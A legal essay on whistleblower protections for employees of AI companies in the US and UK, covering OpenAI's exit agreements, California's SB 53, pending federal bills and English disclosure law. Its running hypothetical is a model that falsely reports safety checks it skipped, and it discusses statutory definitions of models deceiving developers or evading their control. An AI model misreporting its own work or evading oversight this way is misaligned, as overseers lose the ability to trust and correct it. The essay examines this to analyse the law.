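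## OpenAI's exit agreements: American law and lawful AI risks

In May 2024 Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI wanted departing employees to sign. Futurism, which quotes the report, describes terms that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some people that was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Gizmodo, some employees had only a week to decide.

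Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms and to leave them out of future contracts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Business Insider reported that Vox had since published incorporation papers, signed by Altman in April 2023, for the company that handles the equity.

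No court ruled on the agreements, and they would have been hard to challenge. In the cases so far, a company sued and the employee defended herself. OpenAI would not have needed to sue, because it could have cancelled the equity and left the former employee to bring a claim. The non-disparagement clause also covered public facts. A defence for revealing secrets would not have helped a former employee who had revealed none, so she would have needed the public-policy limit on enforcing contracts. Section 178 of the Restatement of Contracts treats forfeiture only as a reason to enforce a term, so her lost equity would have had to count in some other way, perhaps as evidence that she had not agreed freely.

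### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter to AI companies. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. In the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve this, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many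 of the risks "are not yet regulated".

The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement clauses that cover concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first.

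This resembles the exception that Lord Griffiths allowed in the *Spycatcher* case for an officer whom nobody in authority would listen to. But Griffiths imagined an officer who had discovered wrongdoing, and the signatories wanted the same freedom for someone who had discovered a danger but no wrongdoing. They were asking for a voluntary concession, which a court could not enforce against a company that had not agreed to it.

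The most important state law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, either to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says the law's main gap is that it doesn't cover serious risks from lawful conduct. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, but most of the people who build the most advanced models work in California.

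Section 1102.5 is mainly about retaliation, but it also matters when the company sues over the disclosure, because a judge applying section 178 looks to legislation for evidence of public policy, as Bashant did in *Erhart*.

### The researcher's three options without an AI statute

Suppose first that no law written for AI applies to the hypothetical researcher who found the 12 false reports.

Neither the federal immunity for trade secrets nor section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects an employee who writes to a regulator about a lawful AI risk, because she suspects no violation of law. The SEC's rule helps her only if the company has misled investors. In 2024, lawyers for some OpenAI employees relied on the SEC's rules when they wrote to the agency about the exit agreements, but those rules protect reports of securities violations, not safety warnings in general.

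She is left with section 178. She could cite laws like the one in Illinois, and the federal banking law in *Erhart*, as evidence of a policy in favour of warnings about lawful dangers. She could add that the court in *Cariveau* refused to enforce a promise not to talk to regulators. The company would reply that Hixon was hiding misconduct, and that legislators had protected such warnings only in particular places and industries. The company probably has a slightly better argument. But it would have little to gain from suing, since it would lose no customers if the regulator kept the letter confidential. A judge who disliked punishing someone for writing privately to a public body would have enough legal support to find for her.

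The researcher's position is worse if she gives a summary to a journalist. Bashant found that none of the statutes Erhart relied on protected leaks to the press, and the researcher has fewer statutes to rely on. The journalist can very probably publish, because of the rule against prior restraint, but that rule does not release the researcher from her contract. She could argue from the Restatement of Unfair Competition that the 12 false reports are not a trade secret and that a promise to hide them is unreasonable. If that fails, she could try the privilege for public health and safety, though it does not govern contract claims. Almost no decided cases support either argument.

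She would therefore probably be in breach, though it is less clear what she would have to pay. The company would have to prove its loss, and the obvious loss is customers who left after learning something true about the product. Many judges would be uncomfortable awarding damages for that. A clause that cancels her equity requires no proof of loss, which is one reason OpenAI's terms were such an effective threat.

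If the researcher posts the internal documents online, she will almost certainly lose in court. They probably include real trade secrets, and readers don't need the technical details to understand the warning. The Ninth Circuit said that even if it recognised an exception, it would not cover Cafasso, even though she had given her files only to her lawyer. A court could order the researcher to take the documents down, and disclosing trade secrets can be a crime as well as a civil wrong. *Ford v Lane* might help a stranger who copied the documents onto another website, but it would not help her, because she signed the agreement.

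### California's SB 53

California responded to part of this problem with SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

The whistleblowing part is section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw publishes in full. It answers the researcher's questions as follows:

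- **Which employees?** A "covered employee" is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher probably qualifies. A contractor does not, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for weaknesses.
- **Which dangers?** She must have reasonable cause to believe that a "catastrophic risk" from the company's work puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency.
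- **Which recipients?** She can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The section does not mention journalists or the public.

The section forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these disclosures. It does not declare such a contract void, but the ban should have almost the same effect, because a company would break the law by suing on its NDA over such a report. The ban also gives the employee the legislative policy that section 178 requires.

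She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company without waiting for it to sue, if there is reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the section. The order stays in force while the company appeals. In most of the cases so far, only the employer had any use for an early injunction.

Section 1107.1 may leave a gap over trade secrets. It mentions contracts, rules and policies but not trade secrets claims, so a company could sue under trade secrets law instead of for breach of the NDA. The federal immunity has the opposite problem, since it covers trade secrets claims but does not clearly cover contract claims. The employee could reply that the lawsuit was retaliation, which section 1107.1 also forbids, but the text does not settle whether it would count as such.

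### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most lawful risks. In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
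- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises almost every part of this. Nobody can reliably calculate how many people a new kind of failure will hurt, so employees who are unsure may keep quiet. A model that would kill hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. A human-directed cyberattack does not qualify, however destructive.

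Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, use a hypothetical to explain why employees need protection. A company's own tests show that users can persuade its new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. The danger provision of SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported this, because a person directs the attacks and because the damage is well below a billion dollars.

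The researcher with the 12 false reports would also struggle. A model that claims to have done safety checks it skipped might be showing early signs of evading its developer's control, but she would still need reasonable grounds for thinking that this could lead to more than 50 casualties in one incident. She might have them if the model ran parts of a power grid, but probably not if it answered customer emails.

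She has a better argument under the definition of "critical safety incidents", which FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* reproduces. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the 12 logs come from ordinary test runs and her company has reported nothing, she may have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The argument works only if the false reports are deception rather than a glitch, and if they increase the risk of a catastrophe.

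Even a protected report may achieve little, because the recipient may be unable to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### When a company must keep its safety promises

SB 53's transparency rules do more for the researcher. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how it manages them. Breaking either rule violates California law.

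Suppose that her company's framework promises that staff will check the model's safety reports independently before every release, and that her managers skipped the check. Before 2026 this would have been a broken promise and, at worst, negligence. Now it is unlawful, although the model and the 12 logs are the same. The change brings in several of the rules that failed her before:

1. Section 1102.5 covers reports of any violation of law, so every employee can report this one, whether or not she works on safety, and she can report it to any government agency.
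2. The federal immunity for trade secrets applies, because she is reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official.
3. A judge applying section 178 has a clear legislative policy against enforcing her NDA, and a statute that forbids the company to enforce it.

SB 53 therefore gives the safety commitments of the largest developers the kind of legislative backing that the NASD's rules had in *Cariveau*.

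How much SB 53 protects employees depends heavily on what their company's framework says. A company that promises only to "consider" its test results can hardly break that promise, so employees get the most protection at companies that make the most precise commitments, such as an independent check before each release. SB 53 therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep commitments vague. But a company must publish a justification for any material change to its framework, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly once someone has noticed a problem.

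The rules about frameworks and false statements also concern only catastrophic risk. If the company falsely tells customers that its model reports honestly on its own work, it violates SB 53 only if the statement is about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages one. The laundry's circular about prices would not have violated these rules. Even when a violation is clear, section 1102.5 does not protect the researcher if she goes to a journalist.

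### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further in several respects. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. It would protect disclosures about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Independent contractors and former employees could also use it. Disclosures could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager with power to deal with the problem.

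The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, and judges have interpreted it there for three decades. Bullock and Arnold expect that this standard would probably not protect someone reporting fears of highly speculative future harm. The researcher would need to explain who might be hurt and how, not just give a figure of 3 per cent.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object more strongly to the bill's wording about the company's response. An employee would have to prove that the danger exists and that her employer dealt with it inadequately. The law for federal employees does not require the second. Because the bill does not define an adequate response, a company could cite almost anything it had done, however superficial, as a defence.

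This would reverse one result of the iniquity rule, which did not help an employee whose managers had merely been careless. Under the bill, her case would be easiest if her managers had never looked at the logs, because they would not have responded at all. If they had read her analysis, held a meeting and accepted the 3 per cent, the company could say that it had responded appropriately, and she would have to persuade a judge otherwise.

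The bill provides that no contract can waive the rights it creates, so a company could not enforce an NDA over a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to forbid companies from using such terms, as the SEC's rule does. That seems sensible, because few employees will know that a clause they have signed is unenforceable. They also propose protecting public disclosure where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. The current bill would not help the researcher if she went to a journalist.

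Congress had not passed the bill as of July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers were still trying to reconcile the versions, so the amendment was not yet law.

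Obernolte and another House member, Lori Trahan, released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It also protects whistleblowers, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That restriction could well suspend SB 53's framework duty. It is less clear whether it would also suspend the ban on enforcing NDAs, because a rule about employment contracts does not obviously target the development of models.

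In July part of this plan became a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and would let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would make it harder for companies to avoid commitments by writing vague frameworks. The Act would also fit well with Grassley's bill, which protects reports of federal violations but not state ones. Under that bill, reporting a breach of a framework published only under California law would be protected only if the breach also amounted to a substantial and specific danger. The FRONTIER Act would make breaching a framework a federal violation.

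The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action that September. In December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described a federal standard as something the midterm elections could bring. So at the end of 2026, an employee who wants to report a lawful risk has SB 53 in California and the state's general whistleblower law in Illinois. In many other states she has only the arguments from case law.

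### Trade secrets

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such protections could expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI takes the concern seriously in its guide to designing such laws. If a statute protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's employee and learn how the rival trains its models, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

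This is a strong objection to protecting the researcher if she posts the internal documents online, because competitors and people looking for instructions could read them. It is much weaker against protecting a confidential report to an official. Congress accepted in 2016 that people may disclose trade secrets in this way when they suspect a violation of law, and a secret is just as safe with the same official when the report concerns a lawful danger. Bullock and Arnold make a similar reply, pointing out that Grassley's bill covers only reports to government officials or within the company. A government office that handled such reports securely would address most of the remaining concern.

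In their reply, they concede that disclosures to the press should stay unprotected. Meeting the objection does not require that, since a journalist can report that a model falsely claims to have finished its safety checks without printing anything a competitor could use. The Right to Warn signatories made the same distinction, asking for freedom to tell the public about risks as long as trade secrets stayed protected. None of the American statutes or bills described here takes this approach.

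### What has reached the courts

The lawsuits so far are about dismissals. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California state court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that a co-founder dismissed him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. His claims are for retaliation and wrongful discharge, and nobody has asked the court to decide whether he could have told the public what he knew.

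No AI developer appears to have sued an employee for disclosing a safety risk. This offers little reassurance, because a company that can threaten someone's equity may never need to sue, and an employee who keeps quiet because of her NDA gives it nothing to sue over. The Information reports one legal threat in a related dispute. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin-based group, campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one company, which the report does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

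## Google DeepMind's UK contracts: the English defence and lawful AI risks

On 20 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned. She then criticised Google in public, although her contract forbade her to do so for the rest of her life. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that she left because she objected to two contracts. Under Project Nimbus, worth $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel, and a newer contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". She and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive against the Pentagon contract without success. She had always been prepared to lose her job, but saw the risk of a lawsuit from Google as a different matter.

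Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *The Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November, after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises that report and a BBC interview with Liguori, researchers said the clauses could stop them warning the public about the technology they develop. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion.

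A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to former employees, and a spokesperson added that new contracts no longer extend it past employment. The old contracts still do, and the employees want Google to amend them instead of asking people to rely on a statement. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

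Google's statement probably has some legal value. Under promissory estoppel, English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to rely on a contract term if someone has acted on that promise. A former employee who criticised Google after the statement could use this rule, though a company can sometimes withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice. Liguori spoke before the statement, so she could not have relied on it then. The reported statement covers only criticism, so former staff must still keep Google's secrets.

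### Criticism and secrets

A non-disparagement clause and a duty of confidence can apply to different statements. Newspapers had already described Project Nimbus, so Liguori could break the clause by giving her opinion of it without revealing anything. An employee could also break a duty of confidence by publishing test results without criticising anyone.

The public-interest defence excuses a breach of confidence, so it does not directly help someone whose employer sues only over criticism. She would have to challenge the clause or the order the company wants. Under section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act, a company trying to stop publication before trial would normally have to show that it would probably win. She could also quote Lord Justice Sedley, who thought in the London Underground case that a bare contractual promise of silence could not justify stifling public debate. A lifetime ban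 on discussing public facts is close to what he had in mind.

The company would reply that she accepted the term in return for a good job, and that the Court of Appeal in *ABC v Telegraph* treated enforcing agreements as a public interest in itself. That argument is weaker for standard employment terms than it was for the Arcadia settlements. It would also be hard to prove what loss one former engineer's opinion had caused a company of Google's size. No English court appears to have ruled on a lifetime ban of this kind in an AI company's contracts.

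For someone revealing a danger, the whistleblowing statute matters more than either argument, because it can override a non-disparagement clause and an NDA alike.

### A danger that breaks no law

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblowing rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Most disputes under these rules are about dismissal or other retaliation, but section 43J also affects claims over the disclosure itself. The section makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024).

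Under section 43B, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one matter on a list. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and danger to "the health or safety of any individual", whether past, present or likely in the future. The health or safety ground does not mention illegality. The Act confusingly calls every matter on the list a "relevant failure", although this ground does not require anyone to have failed at anything. Deliberate concealment of information about such a danger is a separate ground.

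This is much more generous than California's SB 53, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, because danger to one person is enough. Parliament also decided that a worker may sometimes reveal a danger that is nobody's fault, which is the position the court reached on the defence in *Lion Laboratories*.

The information need not turn out to be right. Employment Cases Update's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017) reproduces the leading judgment on the public-interest requirement. Mohamed Nurmohamed, an estate agent, told directors that the firm was understating profits to reduce the commission of more than 100 senior managers. The employment tribunal did not decide whether this was true, but held that he reasonably believed it, and the Court of Appeal upheld its ruling in his favour. The court thought a tribunal should normally consider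 how many people the disclosure serves, how badly the matter affects them, the nature of the wrongdoing and who committed it. The first two factors would favour the researcher if many customers' safety depends on her company's model, but the last two would help her little because they assume a wrongdoer.

A worker who acts from spite no longer loses protection, though a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to 25 per cent. Lord Justice Stephenson took a similar view of motive in *Lion Laboratories*.

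The Act protects "information", so a bare opinion that a company is reckless does not qualify, and much of what a non-disparagement clause forbids is opinion. A disclosure that is itself a crime does not qualify either, which could matter to staff who work on classified government contracts. A future danger must be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read as more probable than not in *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about a possible breach of law. If the same reading applies to health and safety, the worker must believe that people will probably be in danger, which is easier than showing that someone will probably be hurt.

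The Act covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees of every kind, agency staff and many individual contractors, and its definition of a worker includes people who used to work for the company. It would probably not cover an independent business that tests models with the AI company as its client.

### Whom the Act lets a worker tell

A disclosure on the right subject still needs the right recipient. The conditions become stricter as the audience widens:

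- **The employer, or a lawyer in the course of getting legal advice.** The Act adds no further condition.
- **A prescribed person**, meaning a regulator or other recipient that the government has listed for a particular subject. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that subject, and that what she says is substantially true.
- **Anyone else, including a journalist.** She must believe on reasonable grounds that the information is substantially true, she must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable. She must also have already told her employer or a prescribed person much the same thing, or reasonably fear retaliation if she does. If there is no prescribed person for the matter, a reasonable fear that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence is enough.
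- **Anyone, if the matter is exceptionally serious.** She need not have told anybody first, but the other conditions remain. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the government's guidance, notes that the legislation does not define "exceptionally serious" and leaves tribunals and courts to decide case by case.

A tribunal judges whether a disclosure to a journalist is reasonable by looking at who received it, how serious the matter is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen, and whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidence that the employer owes to someone else. It also considers what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report, and whether the worker followed any procedure her employer had set up. A separate rule on disclosures to ministers applies mainly to public bodies, so it does not help the staff of a private company.

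Lord Griffiths had required an MI5 officer to try almost everyone in authority before speaking publicly, and even then the officer could speak only about iniquity. Under the Act, a worker may be able to go to the press about a lawful danger after telling her employer once, if doing so is reasonable.

Section 43J, however, only makes terms in agreements void, and an equitable duty of confidence does not depend on an agreement. A company could therefore sue in equity instead of contract, or under the 2018 trade secrets regulations, which depend on whether there was a breach of confidence. It would be strange if this succeeded, because Parliament would then have voided the contractual duty but left an equitable duty with the same effect. A judge weighing the public interest would probably treat the Act as a very strong reason to excuse the disclosure, but section 43J does not provide for this,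 so the point should not be treated as settled.

### Is there a regulator for AI safety?

*The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists the prescribed persons and their subjects. The subjects include aviation, food, drinking water and financial services, but do not appear to include AI safety. The government extended the list on 2 June 2026, with additions including private security (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026) and legal services (Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), 2026).

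Some general entries may be wide enough:

- The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about dangers to the public from people's work, in the industries where it enforces safety law.
- Local authorities have a similar remit where they enforce it, which usually includes offices. The prescribed person for the safety of an advanced AI model may therefore be the council that checks the company's office for slippery floors.
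- The Competition and Markets Authority can hear about goods and services that harm consumers' interests. Its entry does not mention any breach of law.
- Members of Parliament can hear about any matter that the list gives to somebody else.

The researcher's belief about the remit must be reasonable but need not be correct. The entry for consumers seems the best fit if ordinary people use the model, and the safety entries seem the best fit if the model helps to run something that could injure people. An MP is a useful recipient in either case because MPs can question ministers in public, though they cannot order a company to delay a release.

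A company would argue that the safety entries cover how people work, such as a builder dropping bricks on passers-by, and not how software behaves after they have sold it. The wording, "arising out of or in connection with the activities of persons at work", is broad enough to cover the software too, but a tribunal might well prefer the narrower reading. If a body is not on the list for the matter, a disclosure to it must meet the same conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper. This could apply to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and probably understands them better than any council does.

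### New limits on NDAs

Parliament has recently restricted NDAs several times, mainly to help victims of crime and mistreatment at work. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 lets victims of crime speak to the police, lawyers and support services despite any NDA they have signed. In April 2026 sexual harassment became a separate ground for a protected disclosure. Section 24 of the Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to the law firm Stone King, will void any term that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* says the rule will start in September 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements.

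The 2025 Act's new rule on harassment does not cover safety risks, and Thompsons Solicitors, a trade union law firm, stresses that the Act does not ban confidentiality clauses altogether. The rule does not appear to depend on whom the worker tells. After 2027, an employee may therefore be free to tell a newspaper that her manager harassed her, while a colleague who wants to tell the newspaper that their employer's product is dangerous must still satisfy all the conditions in the 1998 Act. Parliament could extend the simpler rule to serious dangers, but it would then have to deal with trade secrets and instructions for misuse, which seldom arise in harassment complaints.

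### How dangerous are 12 false reports?

The hypothetical safety researcher would have to explain the danger whether she relied on the Act or on the public-interest defence, but her evidence of 12 false reports of completed safety checks in 400 test runs covers only part of that danger.

If customers ran the model 10,000 times a day and the 3 per cent rate held, it would produce 300 false reports a day. Most would do no harm, because the skipped check would have found nothing wrong. If one skipped check in 1,000 would have caught a dangerous fault, such a fault would get through about every three days. If the figure were one in a million, it would happen about once in nine years. The researcher knows the rate of false reports roughly, since a sample of 400 is consistent with a true rate from under 2 to about 5 per cent. She may have no idea how often a skipped check would have caught a dangerous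 fault, because that depends on what customers use the model for. If they use it to draft emails, there may be no dangerous faults to catch.

English judges did not ask for that kind of precision in *Lion Laboratories* or *W v Egdell*, but the danger was clear in both cases. A wrong breath reading could get a driver convicted, and W had already killed five people. The researcher needs similar evidence of what could go wrong, such as a customer who relies on the model's reports to decide whether a machine is safe to start. The 12 false reports would then be worrying evidence. Otherwise, a judge could reasonably see them as an error rate that the company knows about and may be fixing.

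The company's knowledge counts in its favour, since it may have data from thousands of other runs, a second check that catches the false reports, or a plan to fix the fault before release. Apart from any legal condition, this is the best reason for her to raise the matter inside the company first. If the managers have a good answer, she will learn it before she makes a damaging mistake in public, and if they don't, their silence or poor reply becomes part of her case.

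### Telling a regulator

If the researcher reasonably believes that the false reports endanger people and fall within a prescribed person's remit, her NDA is void so far as it forbids her from writing to that person about them. She does not need to warn her managers first. If the recipient is not prescribed for the matter, she can still rely on the public-interest defence, as Egdell did.

The company's strongest argument is that the recipient can do nothing about the fault. No law forbids releasing a model that has it, so a regulator might file the letter without acting, and the only result would be another copy of the secrets outside the company. The company could also repeat the argument about candour that succeeded for Brevan Howard, and say that she sent more than the official needed.

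These points are stronger against disclosing a large set of files than against sending a letter. A confidential letter to a public body does the company little harm, and a body without power over the model may still be able to warn a minister. *Re a Company's Application* also suggests that a judge would not insist on testing her allegations first, at least if the recipient is responsible for investigating them. She would probably win, although no English court has decided whether the defence covers a report about an AI model, or a report to a body with no power over the danger.

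She could send an expert body a fair amount of detail, as Egdell did. But section 43J protects the disclosure of information and does not give her a general right to copy files, so after *Payone v Logo* she would be safer describing the logs than taking them home.

### Giving a journalist a summary

Suppose the researcher told her managers about the 12 false reports and they decided to release the model anyway. She then gives a journalist a summary that leaves out technical methods and customers' names, and takes no payment for it. Her earlier report meets one of the conditions in the Act. The remaining questions are whether she reasonably believes that people are likely to be in danger and whether going to the press was reasonable.

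The company would have a substantial argument:

1. Nobody has been hurt, and the tests may have been designed to provoke failures that rarely happen in ordinary use.
2. Qualified people considered her analysis and disagreed with it. If any engineer who loses an internal argument may go to the press, no company can promise customers or partners that their information is safe.
3. She promised in writing to keep the results secret, and the Court of Appeal thought in the Prince of Wales case that an express promise arguably carries more weight.
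4. The company cannot answer the story properly without publishing more of its own tests, much as the claimants in *ABC v Telegraph* could not answer the allegations against them.
5. Even a summary tells an attacker that the model sometimes skips safety checks and hides it. Somebody could go looking for the conditions that cause this.
6. She could have written to a prescribed person, who would have kept the matter confidential. *Francome* suggests that a newspaper should not publish what an authority could handle equally well.

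Her own argument begins with the customers, who are the people in danger and can run the checks themselves once they know. A letter to an official with no power over the model would not let them do that. The summary contains nothing that a competitor could use to build a better model. The company's main reason for keeping it secret is that customers might stop trusting the product, which is hardly a legitimate reason to withhold information about their own safety. She could add that the release called for a quick warning, and that Article 10 allows a court to silence her only as far as necessary.

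The fifth point in the company's list is harder to dismiss than it looks, because some faults become dangerous once an attacker knows about them. A model that skips checks at random is a danger mainly to people who do not know about the fault. But if a particular phrase made the model skip checks, publishing even the existence of the phrase would invite people to search for it, and she would have a stronger duty to give the company time to fix the fault.

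A Google DeepMind employee sued for disclosing a missed safety check would probably win if the model were already in use where the missed check could injure people, if her managers had given no good answer, and if nobody with power over the release would listen. She would probably lose if she went to the press first or if the model only drafted emails. Between those cases the result is very hard to predict. No reported English case seems to have upheld the defence after a full trial for an employee who told the press about a lawful danger.

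Section 12(3) would help her before publication, but afterwards the company could still claim damages. It would have the same difficulty proving its loss as an American company. She would still face the cost of defending the claim, and in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs as well.

### Posting the documents online

If she posts the internal documents, including the technical details, she would almost certainly lose. She could argue that outside experts cannot judge a summary, but she could get the same scrutiny by showing the logs to a regulator or to a few independent experts who had promised secrecy, though she would still need to justify disclosing them to the experts.

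The company can also appeal to public safety here, because people could use the technical details as instructions. A court weighing the public interest must count that danger in favour of secrecy, and the danger may also justify an interim injunction under the *Cream Holdings* exception for particularly grave consequences.

It is less clear what would happen to the warning itself. Under the public-interest defence, a judge could order her to take down the documents and still let her repeat the warning, which is roughly how the court in the London Underground case treated the report and its figures. The 1998 Act is less flexible, because the test is whether "the disclosure" was reasonable. If she published the warning and the documents in one post, the company could argue that the whole post was unreasonable and that her NDA applied to all of it. No court seems to have decided whether a tribunal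 may protect only part of a post, so she would be safer publishing the warning on its own.
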